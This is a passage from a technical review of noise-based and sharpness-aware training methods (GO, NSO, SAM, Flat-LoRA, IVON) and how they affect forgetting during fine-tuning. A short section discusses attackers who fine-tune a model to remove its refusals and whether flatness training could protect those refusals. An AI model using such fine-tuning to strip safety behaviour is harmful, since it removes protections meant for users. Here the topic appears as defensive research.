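The effect of the noise also depends on the width of the layers. If a unit has m inputs of typical size 1, the noise in its weights changes its output by about σ√m. With σ = 0.01, that is about 0.3 for 1,000 inputs and 1 for 10,000. *Explicit Regularization in Overparametrized Models via Noise Injection* (Orvieto and Kersting, 2022) shows that this kind of noise can make the variance explode in very wide networks. It also proves that perturbing the layers independently avoids this problem while keeping the useful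 penalty.

If a network can be rescaled without changing its outputs, training with a fixed σ could also reduce the effect of the noise just by making the weights larger. The model would then tolerate noise at that σ better without becoming more robust in any useful sense. Testing with noise scaled to the size of the weights, as Peng and colleagues did, would help to detect this.

### Noise stability optimization

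Plain weight noise does not always help. Zhang, Li and Ju fine-tuned ResNet-34, a pre-trained image classifier, on pictures of aircraft, indoor scenes and diseased retinas. They used SGD and added Gaussian noise to the weights before computing each gradient, which is essentially GO with SGD as its optimiser. Test accuracy was 0.3 to 0.6 percentage points higher than with ordinary SGD, a gain about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

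They suspected that the idea was sound but the estimate of the curvature penalty was too noisy. In the table for the valley, a single draw of +0.1 gives a gradient with a useful part of 0.01, which leads to the flatter region, and a useless part of 0.1. The useless part eventually averages to zero, but in any one step it is ten times as large as the useful part.

The imbalance gets worse as the noise gets smaller. The useless part comes from the slope term g·ε in the expansion and shrinks in proportion to σ, while the useful part comes from the curvature term and shrinks in proportion to σ². Halving σ therefore halves the ratio of the useful part to the useless part, and it takes four times as many draws to compensate.

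Noise stability optimization (NSO) removes the useless part by using each draw twice. It computes the gradient at θ + ε and again at θ − ε, averages the two, and applies the result to the clean weights. Written in terms of the loss, the two expansions are

L(θ + ε) ≈ L(θ) + g·ε + ½ εᵀHε,

L(θ − ε) ≈ L(θ) − g·ε + ½ εᵀHε.

The slope terms cancel exactly for any ε. The curvature terms are the same for ε and −ε, because ε appears twice in εᵀHε and the two sign changes cancel, so these terms remain after averaging. The bottom row of the table shows this result for the valley, which takes only one pair of gradients to produce. NSO lowers the same smoothed loss as GO, and only the quality of the estimate differs. Some randomness remains because εᵀHε still varies from draw to draw, but NSO can reduce it by averaging over several pairs.

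With one pair per step, NSO beat ordinary SGD by 2.5 points on aircraft, 1.4 on indoor scenes and 4.9 on retinas. Each step takes twice as much computation as a step of SGD or GO, which might explain some of the gain. To test this, Zhang, Li and Ju compared NSO with plain noise using two independent draws per step, which takes the same amount of computation. NSO's test accuracy was still 3.6% higher on average. Using two pairs per step instead of one added another 1.2%.

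The shape of the noise mattered less than the pairing. Uniform noise and Laplace noise, which has more extreme values than Gaussian noise, gave similar results. This matches the expansion, which depends only on the noise's mean and variance. Binomial noise did much worse.

Zhang, Li and Ju also tested NSO on a small language model, GPT-2, which they fine-tuned to write out its reasoning before answering questions. On Commonsense QA, a set of everyday questions, accuracy was 39.2% with NSO and 27.7% with SGD. On Strategy QA, whose questions need several steps of reasoning, accuracy was 75.2% with NSO and 68.9% with SGD. These experiments measured how well the model learned the new task but not how much it forgot.

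The weak results for plain noise may not apply to GO. Pre-training takes many more steps than fine-tuning a classifier on a few thousand images, so the useless part of the gradient has more time to average out. Drawing separate noise for each example also helps it average out. Comparing GO and NSO directly in pre-training, with equal computing budgets, would show whether NSO's pairing justifies the extra computation.

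### How is this different from other kinds of noise?

#### Noise in the gradients

Some methods compute the gradient at the clean weights and add random noise to it before the update. The average step is then the same as without noise, so it includes no curvature penalty. The noise can still help training escape from poor regions, and random variation between batches seems to guide SGD towards flat minima in a similar way. But this is an indirect effect of the path that training takes, whereas weight noise changes the function that training minimises.

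#### Noise in the activations

Activations are the numbers that one layer of a network passes to the next. Dropout, a standard training method, sets randomly chosen activations to zero. Continuous dropout multiplies each one by a random number close to 1. If h is the list of activations and W is the next layer's weight matrix, the noisy activations are

h̃ = h ⊙ (1 + ξ), with ξ ~ N(0, σ²I),

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The next layer then computes

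Wh̃ = Wh + W(h ⊙ ξ).

With GO, the noise ε is a matrix of the same shape as W, and the layer computes

(W + ε)h = Wh + εh.

Continuous dropout is equivalent to changing each weight by a random percentage, which is the same for all weights that multiply a given activation. GO adds a separate random number to each weight, and the typical size of that number doesn't depend on the weight's size. If two weights are 0.1 and 0.001, continuous dropout with σ = 0.1 typically changes them by 0.01 and 0.0001, whereas GO with σ = 0.01 typically changes both by 0.01. Small weights therefore get far more noise from GO than from dropout. The two values of σ aren't comparable, because σ is relative to the weight in dropout and absolute in GO.

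Dropout noise grows with the weights, so making the weights larger does not reduce its relative effect. The same is true of the proportional noise that Murray and Edwards used. Chen and colleagues expected continuous dropout and GO to give similar results, but the models trained with GO forgot less. They suggest this is because GO directly targets the average loss under weight noise, but acknowledge that they have no firm explanation.

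#### Noise in the input embeddings

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *NEFTune* (Jain, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) adds noise to these embeddings during fine-tuning, not to the model's weights. The noise is uniform rather than Gaussian. For a text of L tokens with m numbers in each embedding, each noise value is drawn between −1 and 1 and multiplied by α/√(Lm), where α sets the strength. With 250 tokens, 4,000 numbers per embedding and α = 5, no number in an embedding changes by more than 0.005. The noise for the whole text, treated as one vector, has a length of about α/√3, regardless of the number of tokens.

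The noise had a large effect on chat quality. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on Alpaca and had GPT-4 compare its answers with an older OpenAI model's. GPT-4 preferred the fine-tuned model's answers 29.8% of the time without the noise and 64.7% with it. Scores on multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed about the same. Training with noise also produced longer answers, which automatic judges tend to favour, but Jain and colleagues argue that length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

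"NEFTune: Noisy Embeddings Improve Instruction Finetuning" attributes its result to reduced overfitting. The model trained with noise had a higher loss on Alpaca, its training set, and a slightly lower loss on a different set of instructions, and it copied less of the exact wording of the training answers. Reduced overfitting is useful for fine-tuning, but it is not evidence that the weights are in a flatter region. Embedding noise trains the model to handle small changes in its input, and these can imitate only some of the weight changes that later training might make, mainly those in the first layer.

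## How does it differ from sharpness-aware minimisation?

GO lowers the average loss over random changes to the weights. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) lowers the highest loss that any change of limited size can cause. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced it to make image classifiers more accurate on new data. Its objective is

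min over θ of [ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε) ],

where ‖ε‖ is the length of the weight change and ρ is the greatest length allowed. Foret and colleagues also add a standard penalty on large weights.

### One step of SAM

Finding the true maximum would mean searching billions of directions at every training step. SAM uses a shortcut. Over a short enough distance the loss is nearly a straight slope, and the quickest way up a slope is along the gradient. A step therefore goes as follows:

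1. Sample a batch and compute the gradient g of its loss at the current weights θ.
2. Climb a distance ρ along the gradient, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
3. Compute the gradient of the same batch's loss at this higher point.
4. Go back to θ and give the second gradient to an ordinary optimiser, which updates the weights from there.

Suppose a model has two weights, u with curvature 100 and v with curvature 1, so the loss is ½(100u² + v²). At u = 0.01 and v = 0.1, the gradient is 1 for u and 0.1 for v. With ρ = 0.05, the climb takes u to about 0.06 and v to about 0.105, where the gradients are about 6 and 0.105. The climb therefore makes the gradient about six times as large in the steep direction but only 5% larger in the gentle one. GO's noise, by contrast, would leave the average step unchanged here because the curvature is constant.

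This procedure only approximates the gradient of the SAM objective. The direction of the climb depends on θ, which adds terms to the exact gradient that Foret and colleagues drop to save time. When they kept these terms in a trial on one image classifier, its test error was higher, and they could not explain why. They also tried up to five climbing steps instead of one to find the worst point. Near the end of training the longer search found worse points, but the test error on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures, was 2.77% with either one step or five. SAM's success on images therefore doesn't seem to depend on finding the true worst case.

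### Why SAM costs twice as much

SAM computes two gradients per step, while GO computes one. SAM uses the first gradient to choose where to compute the second, so the two can't be computed in parallel.

Foret and colleagues allowed for this by running ordinary training for longer. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a ResNet-152 classifier trained with SAM had an error rate of 18.5% after 200 passes through the data. Without SAM, its error rate was 20.9% after 400 passes, which take about the same computation, and 20.3% at its best.

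Combining SAM with LoRA raises another difficulty. If the climb changes both of LoRA's small matrices, B and A, at once, their product becomes

(B + E_B)(A + E_A) = BA + E_B A + B E_A + E_B E_A,

so the effect of each change depends on the other matrix, and the worst pair of small changes may be far from the worst change to the full weights. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *EFlat-LoRA*, estimate the gradient for the full weight matrix from the two LoRA gradients, work out the climb from that, and then apply it through B alone. The match is approximate, because changing B can alter the full matrix in only a limited set of ways. They also replace the first gradient of each step with a running average of earlier climbs, which brings the cost back to one gradient per step. On a set of language-understanding tasks, this version scored 1.0% higher on average than plain LoRA. Deng and colleagues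 were measuring performance on the new task, and not how much the model forgot.

### Total curvature against the steepest direction

GO penalises the trace of the Hessian, and exact worst-case training would penalise its largest eigenvalue.

Take a model with 1,000 directions, one with curvature 100 and 999 with curvature 1. The trace is 100 + 999 = 1,099, so a change of length r raises the loss by

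- worst case: ½ × 100 × r² = 50r²
- average: ½ × (1,099 / 1,000) × r² ≈ 0.55r²

The worst change to the weights does about 91 times as much damage as random noise of equal length. Damage grows with the square of the length, so the noise must be √91, or about 9.5, times as long to do the same damage.

The gap is wider in real networks. In *Revisiting Random Weight Perturbation for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ordinary SGD, then moved its weights either randomly or along the gradient. The random noise had to be roughly 100 times as long as the gradient step to raise the training loss by the same amount. If the quadratic formula held over these distances, the curvature along the gradient would be about 10,000 times the mean.

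The two penalties can rank models in opposite orders. Call the model above A, and compare it with a model B that has curvature 2 in all 1,000 directions. For changes of length 0.1:

| | Trace | Largest eigenvalue | Average rise | Worst rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1,099 | 100 | 0.0055 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 2,000 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The training loss is lower at A under noise training and lower at B under worst-case training. B is better if later training might move the weights along A's one steep direction; otherwise A is better.

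The penalties still overlap. The eigenvalues at a minimum are never negative, so the trace is at least as large as the largest eigenvalue, and a model with a very small trace can't have a very steep direction. The converse is much weaker, because with billions of directions the trace can be large even when the largest eigenvalue is small.

The strength of each method's penalty on the steepest direction depends on its settings. Foret and colleagues found ρ = 0.05 a good default for image classifiers, which gives a penalty of ½ρ² = 0.00125 for each unit of the largest eigenvalue. GO with σ = 0.01 has a penalty of ½σ² = 0.00005 for each unit of curvature in any direction. At these settings, SAM penalises curvature in the steepest direction 25 times as strongly as GO does, but GO also penalises curvature in all the other directions.

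### What does SAM penalise in practice?

In practice, SAM only approximates worst-case training, because it moves the weights uphill along the gradient of a single batch. In *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, Wen, Ma and Li (2022) worked out which weights this procedure favours among those that fit the training data equally well.

Their first result seems to count against SAM. If training exactly minimised the loss at the top of the climb, it would favour weights where the smallest non-zero eigenvalue is low. Very close to a minimum, it could settle at a point where the gradient lies along the gentlest slope, so that the climb raises the loss very little even if the steepest direction stays as steep as before.

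The approximate SAM step avoids this problem. In the two-weight example, the second gradient was far larger than the first in the steep direction. Near the bottom of the bowl, this larger gradient carries the weights past the minimum and up the opposite side, and the next step carries them back. Movement in the gentler directions becomes small by comparison, so the gradient eventually aligns with the steepest direction, and so does the climb. Wen and colleagues prove this for a bowl of constant curvature and then extend the result to more general losses.

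The bouncing flattens the model the same way noise did in the widening valley described earlier. Each gradient comes from a point partway up a wall, and the walls slope towards the wider part of the valley. Random noise moves the weights a little way up every wall at once, so it reduces the sum of the curvatures. SAM with the whole training set in each batch moves them only up the steepest wall, so it reduces the largest curvature, which is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian.

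This changes when each batch holds a single example. Suppose the model outputs one number per example and fits every example exactly. The loss on one example then curves only in the direction that changes that example's output, so its Hessian has only one nonzero eigenvalue, which equals its trace. Over many steps, SAM reduces the average of these eigenvalues. That average is the trace of the full Hessian, which Gaussian noise also reduces.

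No proof covers the batch sizes in between, which are the ones people use. The loss on a batch of several examples is curved in several directions, and the most sharply curved one differs from batch to batch, so the gradients can't align with all of them. SAM in practice probably penalises something between the largest eigenvalue and the trace. The proofs also assume that ρ and the learning rate are very small. A language model doesn't meet the conditions of the single-example result, because it has many possible output tokens and doesn't fit its training text exactly.

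The experiments of Foret and colleagues are consistent with this. In one image classifier, SAM reduced the largest eigenvalue from about 24 to 1.0 and its ratio to the fifth largest from as much as 11.4 to 2.6, so the steepest direction flattened more than the ones just below it. But SAM gave better accuracy on new data when it computed a separate climb for each small part of a batch, which brings it closer to penalising the trace.

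The theoretical case for SAM also begins with Gaussian noise. The proof bounds the error on new data using the average loss under random noise, then replaces that average with the maximum, which is larger. As Wen and colleagues point out, the bound with the average is tighter, so the theory is a better argument for noise training than for SAM.

Away from a minimum, SAM penalises the length of the gradient as well as curvature, because its climb raises the loss by ρ‖g‖ to leading order. Gaussian noise does not penalise gradient length. Language-model pre-training stops short of a minimum, so this part of SAM's penalty could matter there, and results proved at a minimum may not describe pre-training well.

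### SAM as a relaxed Bayesian method

SAM and noise training also have a mathematical connection. Bayesian methods describe the weights with a probability distribution instead of a single setting. The simplest choice is a Gaussian centred on θ, with the same fixed standard deviation σ for every weight. Finding the best centre then means minimising

E[L(θ + ε)] + (δ/2)‖θ‖², with ε ~ N(0, σ²I),

where δ sets the strength of a penalty on large weights. The first term is GO's smoothed loss. Möllenhoff and Khan (2022), in *SAM as an Optimal Relaxation of Bayes*, showed how to turn this objective into SAM's.

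They write the average of the negative loss, −L, as a function of the Gaussian's mean and mean square. They then replace this function with its Fenchel biconjugate, the highest convex (bowl-shaped) function that never rises above it. For a bumpy curve, the biconjugate looks like a string pulled tight underneath. When they work it out for a Gaussian, the average disappears and a maximum takes its place:

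max over ε of [ L(θ + ε) − ‖ε‖²/(2σ²) ].

The relaxed objective is the highest loss nearby, minus a penalty for distance. A larger σ weakens this penalty, so the maximum covers a wider area. SAM instead sets a hard limit, ρ, on distance. Möllenhoff and Khan prove that for every ρ there is a σ at which SAM and the relaxed objective have the same best weights, provided that the worst change to the weights has the full length ρ.

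The proof explains why ρ and σ play similar roles, but it doesn't mean that SAM and GO find the same model. It equates SAM with the relaxed objective, while GO minimises the original one. Using a lower bound for −L replaces the average loss with something higher, and as models A and B show, an average and a maximum can favour different weights. Li and colleagues similarly note that real networks don't attain the relaxation, so a gap remains between the two objectives.

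The connection produced a new algorithm, Bayesian SAM (bSAM), which learns a separate σ for each weight from a running average like the one Adam keeps. It adds Gaussian noise to the weights, then changes them in the direction that increases the loss, taking larger steps for weights with a larger σ. Hinton and van Camp had earlier proposed giving each weight its own noise level. Möllenhoff and Khan report that bSAM is more accurate than SAM in some standard tests and also gives reasonable estimates of the model's uncertainty.

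### Random weight perturbation as a rival

Image researchers call noise training random weight perturbation, and they were comparing it with SAM before Chen and colleagues proposed GO. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) traces the method to 1996 and credits Bisla and colleagues (2022) with using Gaussian weight noise to smooth the loss surface, which is also GO's objective. In these comparisons, SAM usually gave better accuracy. For example, Foret and colleagues found that steps along the gradient worked better than random steps of a fixed length.

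Li and colleagues argue that noise did worse because it has to be long to have much effect. Short noise hardly raises the loss and so teaches the model little, while long noise makes training unstable. They prove an upper bound on the average squared gradient during training, and one term in it, 2β²σ²d, doesn't shrink however long training lasts. Here β limits how fast the gradient can change, and σ²d is the squared length of the noise. The actual average may be below the bound, but this term shows why stronger noise could stop the model from settling at a minimum of the ordinary loss.

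Their remedy, mixed random weight perturbation (m-RWP), trains on a weighted average of the noisy and clean losses:

λE[L(θ + ε)] + (1 − λ)L(θ).

Each step needs one gradient at the noisy weights and one at the clean weights. Neither depends on the other, so two sets of processors can compute them at the same time, even on different batches. The total computation matches SAM's, but the time per step is the same as in ordinary training. A second version also uses past gradients to shape the noise. Li and colleagues report these results for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet:

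| Method | Gradients per step | Time per step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAM | 2, in sequence | 2× | 77.15% |
| Noise | 1 | 1× | 76.77% |
| Noise shaped by past gradients | 1 | 1× | 77.02% |
| Mixed | 2, in parallel | 1× | 77.82% |
| Mixed, with shaped noise | 2, in parallel | 1× | 78.04% |

It isn't obvious why mixing should help. Where the curvature formula holds, the mixed loss is roughly L(θ) + (λσ²/2)Tr(H), so mixing with λ = ½ has the same penalty as pure noise with σ about 30% smaller. One advantage is a steadier gradient, since for the same penalty the random part that the noise adds to the gradient is about 30% smaller with λ = ½ than with pure noise. Using two batches per step would make the gradient steadier still. The gain could also come from noise too strong for the formula to hold.

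Plain noise was 0.38 points behind SAM with half the computation, a gap small enough that details of the training could close it. But this test measured accuracy on new pictures, and a method can do better on that without reducing forgetting.

### Which should protect better against fine-tuning?

The case for noise depends on a conjecture by Chen and colleagues that benign fine-tuning does no more harm than a random change to the weights. If that is right, the mean curvature determines how much a model forgets, and SAM mainly flattens a few steep directions that fine-tuning rarely takes. In their small pre-training experiment, the model trained with GO forgot less than the one trained with SAM.

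Fine-tuning may not resemble noise, because gradient descent moves fastest where the new loss is steepest. If the new data resemble the old, the two losses are likely to be steep in some of the same directions. Even a small overlap can greatly increase the curvature along a fine-tuning step. Suppose a step in model A has 10% of its squared length in the steep direction and the rest in the gentle ones. The curvature along the step is then 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 1 = 10.9, about ten times the mean, although the step is still more than 70 degrees from the steep direction.

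The case for worst-case training is strongest when the fine-tuning is harmful. Someone who wants to remove a model's refusals can choose the fine-tuning data, which gives them some control over the direction in which the weights move. A low average loss over all directions gives little protection if the attacker needs only one. Chen and colleagues describe harmful fine-tuning as moving along nearly worst-case directions.

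However, the harmful direction they tested was steep only for safety. SAM flattens the steepest direction of the loss it trains on. In pre-training, that loss is measured on web text, and its steepest direction may be unrelated to refusals, which the model hasn't learned yet. To protect refusals directly, a developer would have to apply SAM, or noise, to a loss that measures them.

Another problem for SAM is how far fine-tuning moves the weights. With ρ = 0.05, SAM tests the loss only 0.05 away from the current weights, while the longer Alpaca run moved Qwen2.5-7B more than 60 times as far. Noise has the same problem, since σ = 0.01 moves the weights only about 0.01 along any one direction. Both methods therefore rely on the loss staying flat well beyond the distance they test. Only the harmful run, which moved the weights 0.071, stayed close to SAM's range. However, these values of ρ and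 σ come from much smaller models than Qwen.

Researchers could test the competing assumptions by measuring the curvature along real fine-tuning steps. If s is the unit vector from the original weights towards the fine-tuned ones, the curvature along it is sᵀHs, which can be computed without storing the whole Hessian H. This value should be close to the mean eigenvalue of H for benign fine-tuning if that resembles noise, and close to the largest eigenvalue for harmful fine-tuning if that follows the worst direction. Researchers would need to cover several datasets and use separate losses for general text and refusals. They should also measure the slope g·s, because the original model isn't exactly at a minimum.

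In a second experiment, researchers would train otherwise identical models with Adam, GO and SAM, using the same amount of compute for each method and tuning σ and ρ equally carefully. They would fine-tune every model on benign and harmful data until each had learned the new task equally well, then compare what the models had lost. If the theory is right, the GO models should lose less after benign fine-tuning and the SAM models less after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers should also vary the number of examples SAM uses for each climb. With very few, SAM's results should move towards GO's, because both methods would then penalise something close to the trace.

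## How is noise used during fine-tuning itself?

Chen and colleagues used GO's noise only in pre-training, so the evidence on noise in fine-tuning comes from other methods. Most of these build on LoRA, and they aim to improve accuracy on new examples of the fine-tuning task.

Noise added during fine-tuning penalises the curvature of the loss on the new data. The objective doesn't include the loss on the old data, so nothing in it directly discourages forgetting. A model fine-tuned with noise might keep its new skill better through a later round of training. It might also keep more of its older abilities if the two losses are steep in similar directions, but researchers can only find out by measuring the loss on the old data.

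### Why noise on LoRA's small matrices misses most directions

LoRA learns a change, BA, to each frozen weight matrix W. If W has m rows and n columns, B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is a small number such as 8. Since training updates only B and A, the obvious approach is to add noise only to them. With noise E₁ on B and E₂ on A, the full matrix changes by

(B + E₁)(A + E₂) − BA = E₁A + BE₂ + E₁E₂.

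Each row of E₁A is a linear combination of the r rows of A, and each column of BE₂ is a linear combination of the r columns of B. The last term has little effect because it is the product of two small matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix with r = 8, E₁A and BE₂ together cover r(m + n − r) = 65,472 of the 16.8 million independent directions, so the noise leaves the other 99.6% almost untested.

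At the start of training it covers even fewer. LoRA begins with B = 0 so that the model starts out unchanged, which means only E₁A has any effect. If A maps an input to zero, the noise doesn't alter the layer's output for that input. Li, He and colleagues (2024) argue in *Flat-LoRA* that B stays small during training, so a SAM climb on the two matrices keeps roughly the form E₁A.

After training, developers usually add BA to W and use the merged model. Its loss may be flat in the directions the noise covered and steep in others.

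### How Flat-LoRA works

Flat-LoRA adds noise to the whole merged matrix but still trains only A and B:

min over A, B of E[L(W + BA + ε)].

A training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the merged weights W′ = W + BA and the length of each row.
2. Choose a random seed, generate noise for every entry of W′, and add it.
3. Run the batch through the noisy model and compute the gradients for A and B.
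4. Generate the same noise again from the seed and the stored row lengths, and subtract it.
5. Update A and B with an ordinary optimiser.

If G is the gradient for the full matrix at the noisy weights, the gradients in step 3 are GAᵀ for B and BᵀG for A. Noise in any direction of the full matrix can change G, but training changes only A and B. Flat-LoRA can therefore reach a flatter region only through low-rank changes to the matrix.

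The noise for a weight in row i has standard deviation

σ‖W′ᵢ‖/√n,

where ‖W′ᵢ‖ is the length of the row. Dividing by √n turns this length into the typical size of one weight in the row. With σ = 0.05, the value that Li and colleagues used for language models, the noise is about 5% of a typical weight. If someone multiplies a row by ten, its noise also grows tenfold, which avoids the rescaling problem that affects a fixed σ. The noise also has the same relative effect in wide and narrow layers. If the inputs average zero, it raises the variance of each output by a factor of 1 + σ², or 0.25%, however many inputs there are.

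Li and colleagues recommend raising σ gradually during training. They fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on a single graphics card, where Flat-LoRA increased memory use from 23.49 to 23.61 gigabytes and training time from 7 hours 22 minutes to 7 hours 33 minutes. These are its gains over plain LoRA, both with rank 8:

| Model | Task | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Base | Language understanding, five datasets | 0.48 points |
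| CLIP ViT-B/32 | Image classification, five datasets | 0.56 points |
| Llama 2-7B | Chat, graded by GPT-4 | 0.20 on a ten-point scale |
| Llama 2-7B | Mathematics (GSM8K) | 3.18 points |
| Llama 2-7B | Programming (HumanEval) | 3.08 points |

The mathematics result is the most convincing. Accuracy rose from 57.47% to 60.65%, slightly above the 59.36% from fine-tuning all the weights, and repeated runs varied by only about half a point. The gain on HumanEval amounts to only about five of its 164 problems.

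Training details can matter more than noise, however. Li and colleagues note that an earlier paper reported only 42.08% for plain LoRA on GSM8K, 15 points below their own LoRA result. That gap is almost five times the gain from noise. It doesn't undermine their comparison, because they used the same settings for both of their own models, but the gain might be different with another baseline.

The noise seems to work partly by reducing overfitting. With T5-Base at rank 16, Flat-LoRA beat plain LoRA by 0.57 points on average, but by 1.19 on CoLA and 0.94 on MRPC, two of the smaller datasets. On MRPC, plain LoRA could get worse as the rank increased, while Flat-LoRA largely avoided this problem.

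### Flat-LoRA or a SAM-style method?

Li and colleagues also compared noise with SAM, applying each to either the small matrices or the full one. They used T5-Base on CoLA and MRPC:

| Method | Weights changed | CoLA | MRPC | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | None | 82.87% | 88.56% | 1× |
| SAM | A and B | 83.31% | 88.98% | 2× |
| SAM | Full matrix | 83.67% | 89.26% | 2× |
| Noise | A and B | 83.19% | 88.81% | 1× |
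| Noise | Full matrix | 83.61% | 89.59% | 1× |

Both methods did better on the full matrix, as expected from the argument about missing directions. But the differences were at most about 0.8 points, and the standard deviations over three runs ranged from 0.2 to 0.7. Noise on the full matrix was about as accurate as SAM and took half the time. SAM also has to store a change for every weight in the matrix.

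EFlat-LoRA, the method of Deng and colleagues, makes SAM cheaper by moving only B and reusing a running average of earlier climbs. Moving B alone changes the full matrix by E₁A, so EFlat-LoRA reaches only a small share of the directions that Flat-LoRA's noise covers. Deng and colleagues also report results for a method they call "Flat-LoRA", but this is their own version of SAM with two gradients per step, and it contains no Gaussian noise. Neither paper compares Gaussian Flat-LoRA with EFlat-LoRA, so the figures below come from separate experiments:

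| | Flat-LoRA | EFlat-LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Change to the weights | Random, full matrix | Uphill, B only |
| Gradients per step | 1 | 1 |
| Extra training time | 2.5% (Llama 2-7B) | 12% and 18% (GPT-2 Medium and Large) |
| Extra memory | 0.12 GB | 0 to 0.4 GB |
| Language-understanding gain | 0.48 points (T5-Base, 5 tasks) | 1.0 point (RoBERTa-large, 8 tasks) |

EFlat-LoRA has a larger gain in language understanding than Flat-LoRA, but the comparison overstates its advantage. About two-thirds of its gain comes from CoLA and MRPC, and the two papers appear to score CoLA differently. On the other four tasks they share, EFlat-LoRA improves on LoRA by an average of 0.65 points and Flat-LoRA by 0.40. Deng and colleagues also took their LoRA scores from an earlier paper, so differences in the training setup could explain some of EFlat-LoRA's gain.

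Flat-LoRA has lower overhead than EFlat-LoRA and stronger evidence on large language models. The largest text-only model Deng and colleagues tested was GPT-2 Large, with 774 million weights. On a text-generation task, EFlat-LoRA raised the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference texts, from 69.9 to 70.2. They also tested Qwen-VL-Chat, which takes images as well as text. Its accuracy on science questions rose from 90.1% with LoRA to 91.6% with EFlat-LoRA at a climb length of 0.2, but three other lengths gave slightly lower accuracy than LoRA.

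Reusing earlier ascent steps seems to reduce accuracy somewhat. When Deng and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on a few examples, the average score was 80.0 with LoRA, 82.3 with EFlat-LoRA and 83.1 with the slower version of EFlat-LoRA.

### IVON: learning a noise level for each weight

Flat-LoRA gives every weight in a row the same amount of noise, whereas Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON) learns a separate noise level for each weight in A and B. Cong, Daheim and colleagues (2024) first applied IVON to LoRA in *Variational Low-Rank Adaptation Using IVON*, and reported 2.8% higher accuracy on Llama-2-7B than with AdamW, a common version of Adam. Their fuller study is *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025).

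IVON learns a mean and a variance v for each weight. It minimises

E[ℓ(θ)] + (1/λ) KL(q‖p), with θ ~ q.

Here ℓ is the loss, q is the Gaussian with the learned means and variances, and p is a fixed Gaussian centred on zero. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much q differs from p, and λ acts like the number of training examples. Near a minimum, noise raises the loss, so minimising the first term alone would shrink every variance to zero. The second term prevents this because it grows without limit as a variance approaches zero.

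For a weight with curvature h, the part of the objective that depends on v is approximately

½(h + δ)v − (1/2λ) ln v,

where δ is the strength of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. This is lowest when

v = 1/(λ(h + δ)).

IVON adds less noise to weights where the loss curves more sharply. With λ = 10,000 and a negligible δ, a weight with curvature 1 gets noise with standard deviation 0.01, and a weight with curvature 0.01 gets noise with standard deviation 0.1.

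Substituting this variance back into the objective leaves a penalty of (1/2λ) ln(h + δ), plus a constant. IVON therefore penalises roughly the logarithm of curvature, while GO penalises curvature itself. Reducing a curvature from 100 to 50 lowers GO's penalty a hundred times as much as reducing one from 1 to 0.5, but the two reductions lower IVON's penalty by about the same amount.

IVON estimates the curvature from the gradients it already computes. It multiplies each gradient by the noise added to the weights for that gradient, then divides by the variance of the noise. In the earlier example with curvature 100, noise of +0.1 and −0.1 gave gradients of 15 and −5. The two estimates are 15 × 0.1 / 0.01 = 150 and (−5) × (−0.1) / 0.01 = 50, and their average is 100. IVON keeps a running average of these estimates, whereas Adam keeps a running average of squared gradients. In a timing test,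 IVON added 1.5 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 167 milliseconds.

Cong and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on six sets of commonsense questions. Average accuracy was 80.8% with IVON and 79.5% with AdamW, and IVON did better on five of the six sets. IVON also reduced the calibration error, the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy, from 18.7 to 13.3 percentage points. On GSM8K, with a majority vote over 32 answers, Qwen-2.5-3B scored 68.31% with IVON and 66.87% with AdamW.

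Some of these gains come from pruning. After training with IVON, Cong and colleagues set the 10% of adapter weights with the largest variances to zero. This noticeably improved calibration, and they call it essential for the mathematics results. The noise probably helps somewhat by itself, since the average score of DeBERTa-v3-base, a smaller language model, still rose from 87.6 to 88.1 without pruning.

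IVON improved accuracy even though it adds noise only to A and B, so a model may not need to be flat in every direction of the full matrix to do well on a new task. Testing Flat-LoRA and IVON on the same models, with no pruning, would help show how much the extra directions matter.

### Noise stability optimization

Zhang and colleagues tested noise stability optimization (NSO) by fine-tuning models without LoRA. On GPT-2, NSO did better than SAM, which takes about the same computation, on both question-answering tasks:

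| Task | Method | Accuracy | Trace | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense QA | SGD | 27.7% | 372 | 19 |
| | SAM | 32.7% | 288 | 15 |
| | NSO | 39.2% | 208 | 13 |
| Strategy QA | SGD | 68.9% | 294 | 44 |
| | SAM | 71.1% | 249 | 42 |
| | NSO | 75.2% | 193 | 33 |

NSO reduced the largest eigenvalue more than SAM did, although SAM is the one designed to flatten the steepest direction. The theoretical difference between the two penalties may therefore matter less in practice than how well each method estimates its penalty. GPT-2 is also a weak model for these tasks, and stronger models may benefit less. On Commonsense QA, ordinary training barely beat the 20% expected from guessing among five options.

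NSO was more accurate than SAM on all six image-classification tasks, by 0.6 to 2.0 points. It was also more accurate than SGD on five of them, but on Caltech-256 SGD reached 80.0% and NSO 78.1%.

Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on how much worse a fine-tuned model can do on new examples of the same task than on its training data. The main term is approximately

√(Cαr²/n),

where C is the highest possible loss, α is the largest trace allowed, r is the distance that fine-tuning can move the weights, and n is the number of training examples. Halving the trace reduces this term by about 29%, and halving the distance halves it. In practice, too, NSO worked well alongside a penalty on distance from the original weights. Adding NSO to this penalty or to data augmentation, which trains on altered copies of the pictures, reduced test loss by 16.3% on average.

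Zhang and colleagues' bound and experiments concern only the new task, whereas forgetting depends on the curvature of the old loss.

### Does noise during fine-tuning reduce forgetting?

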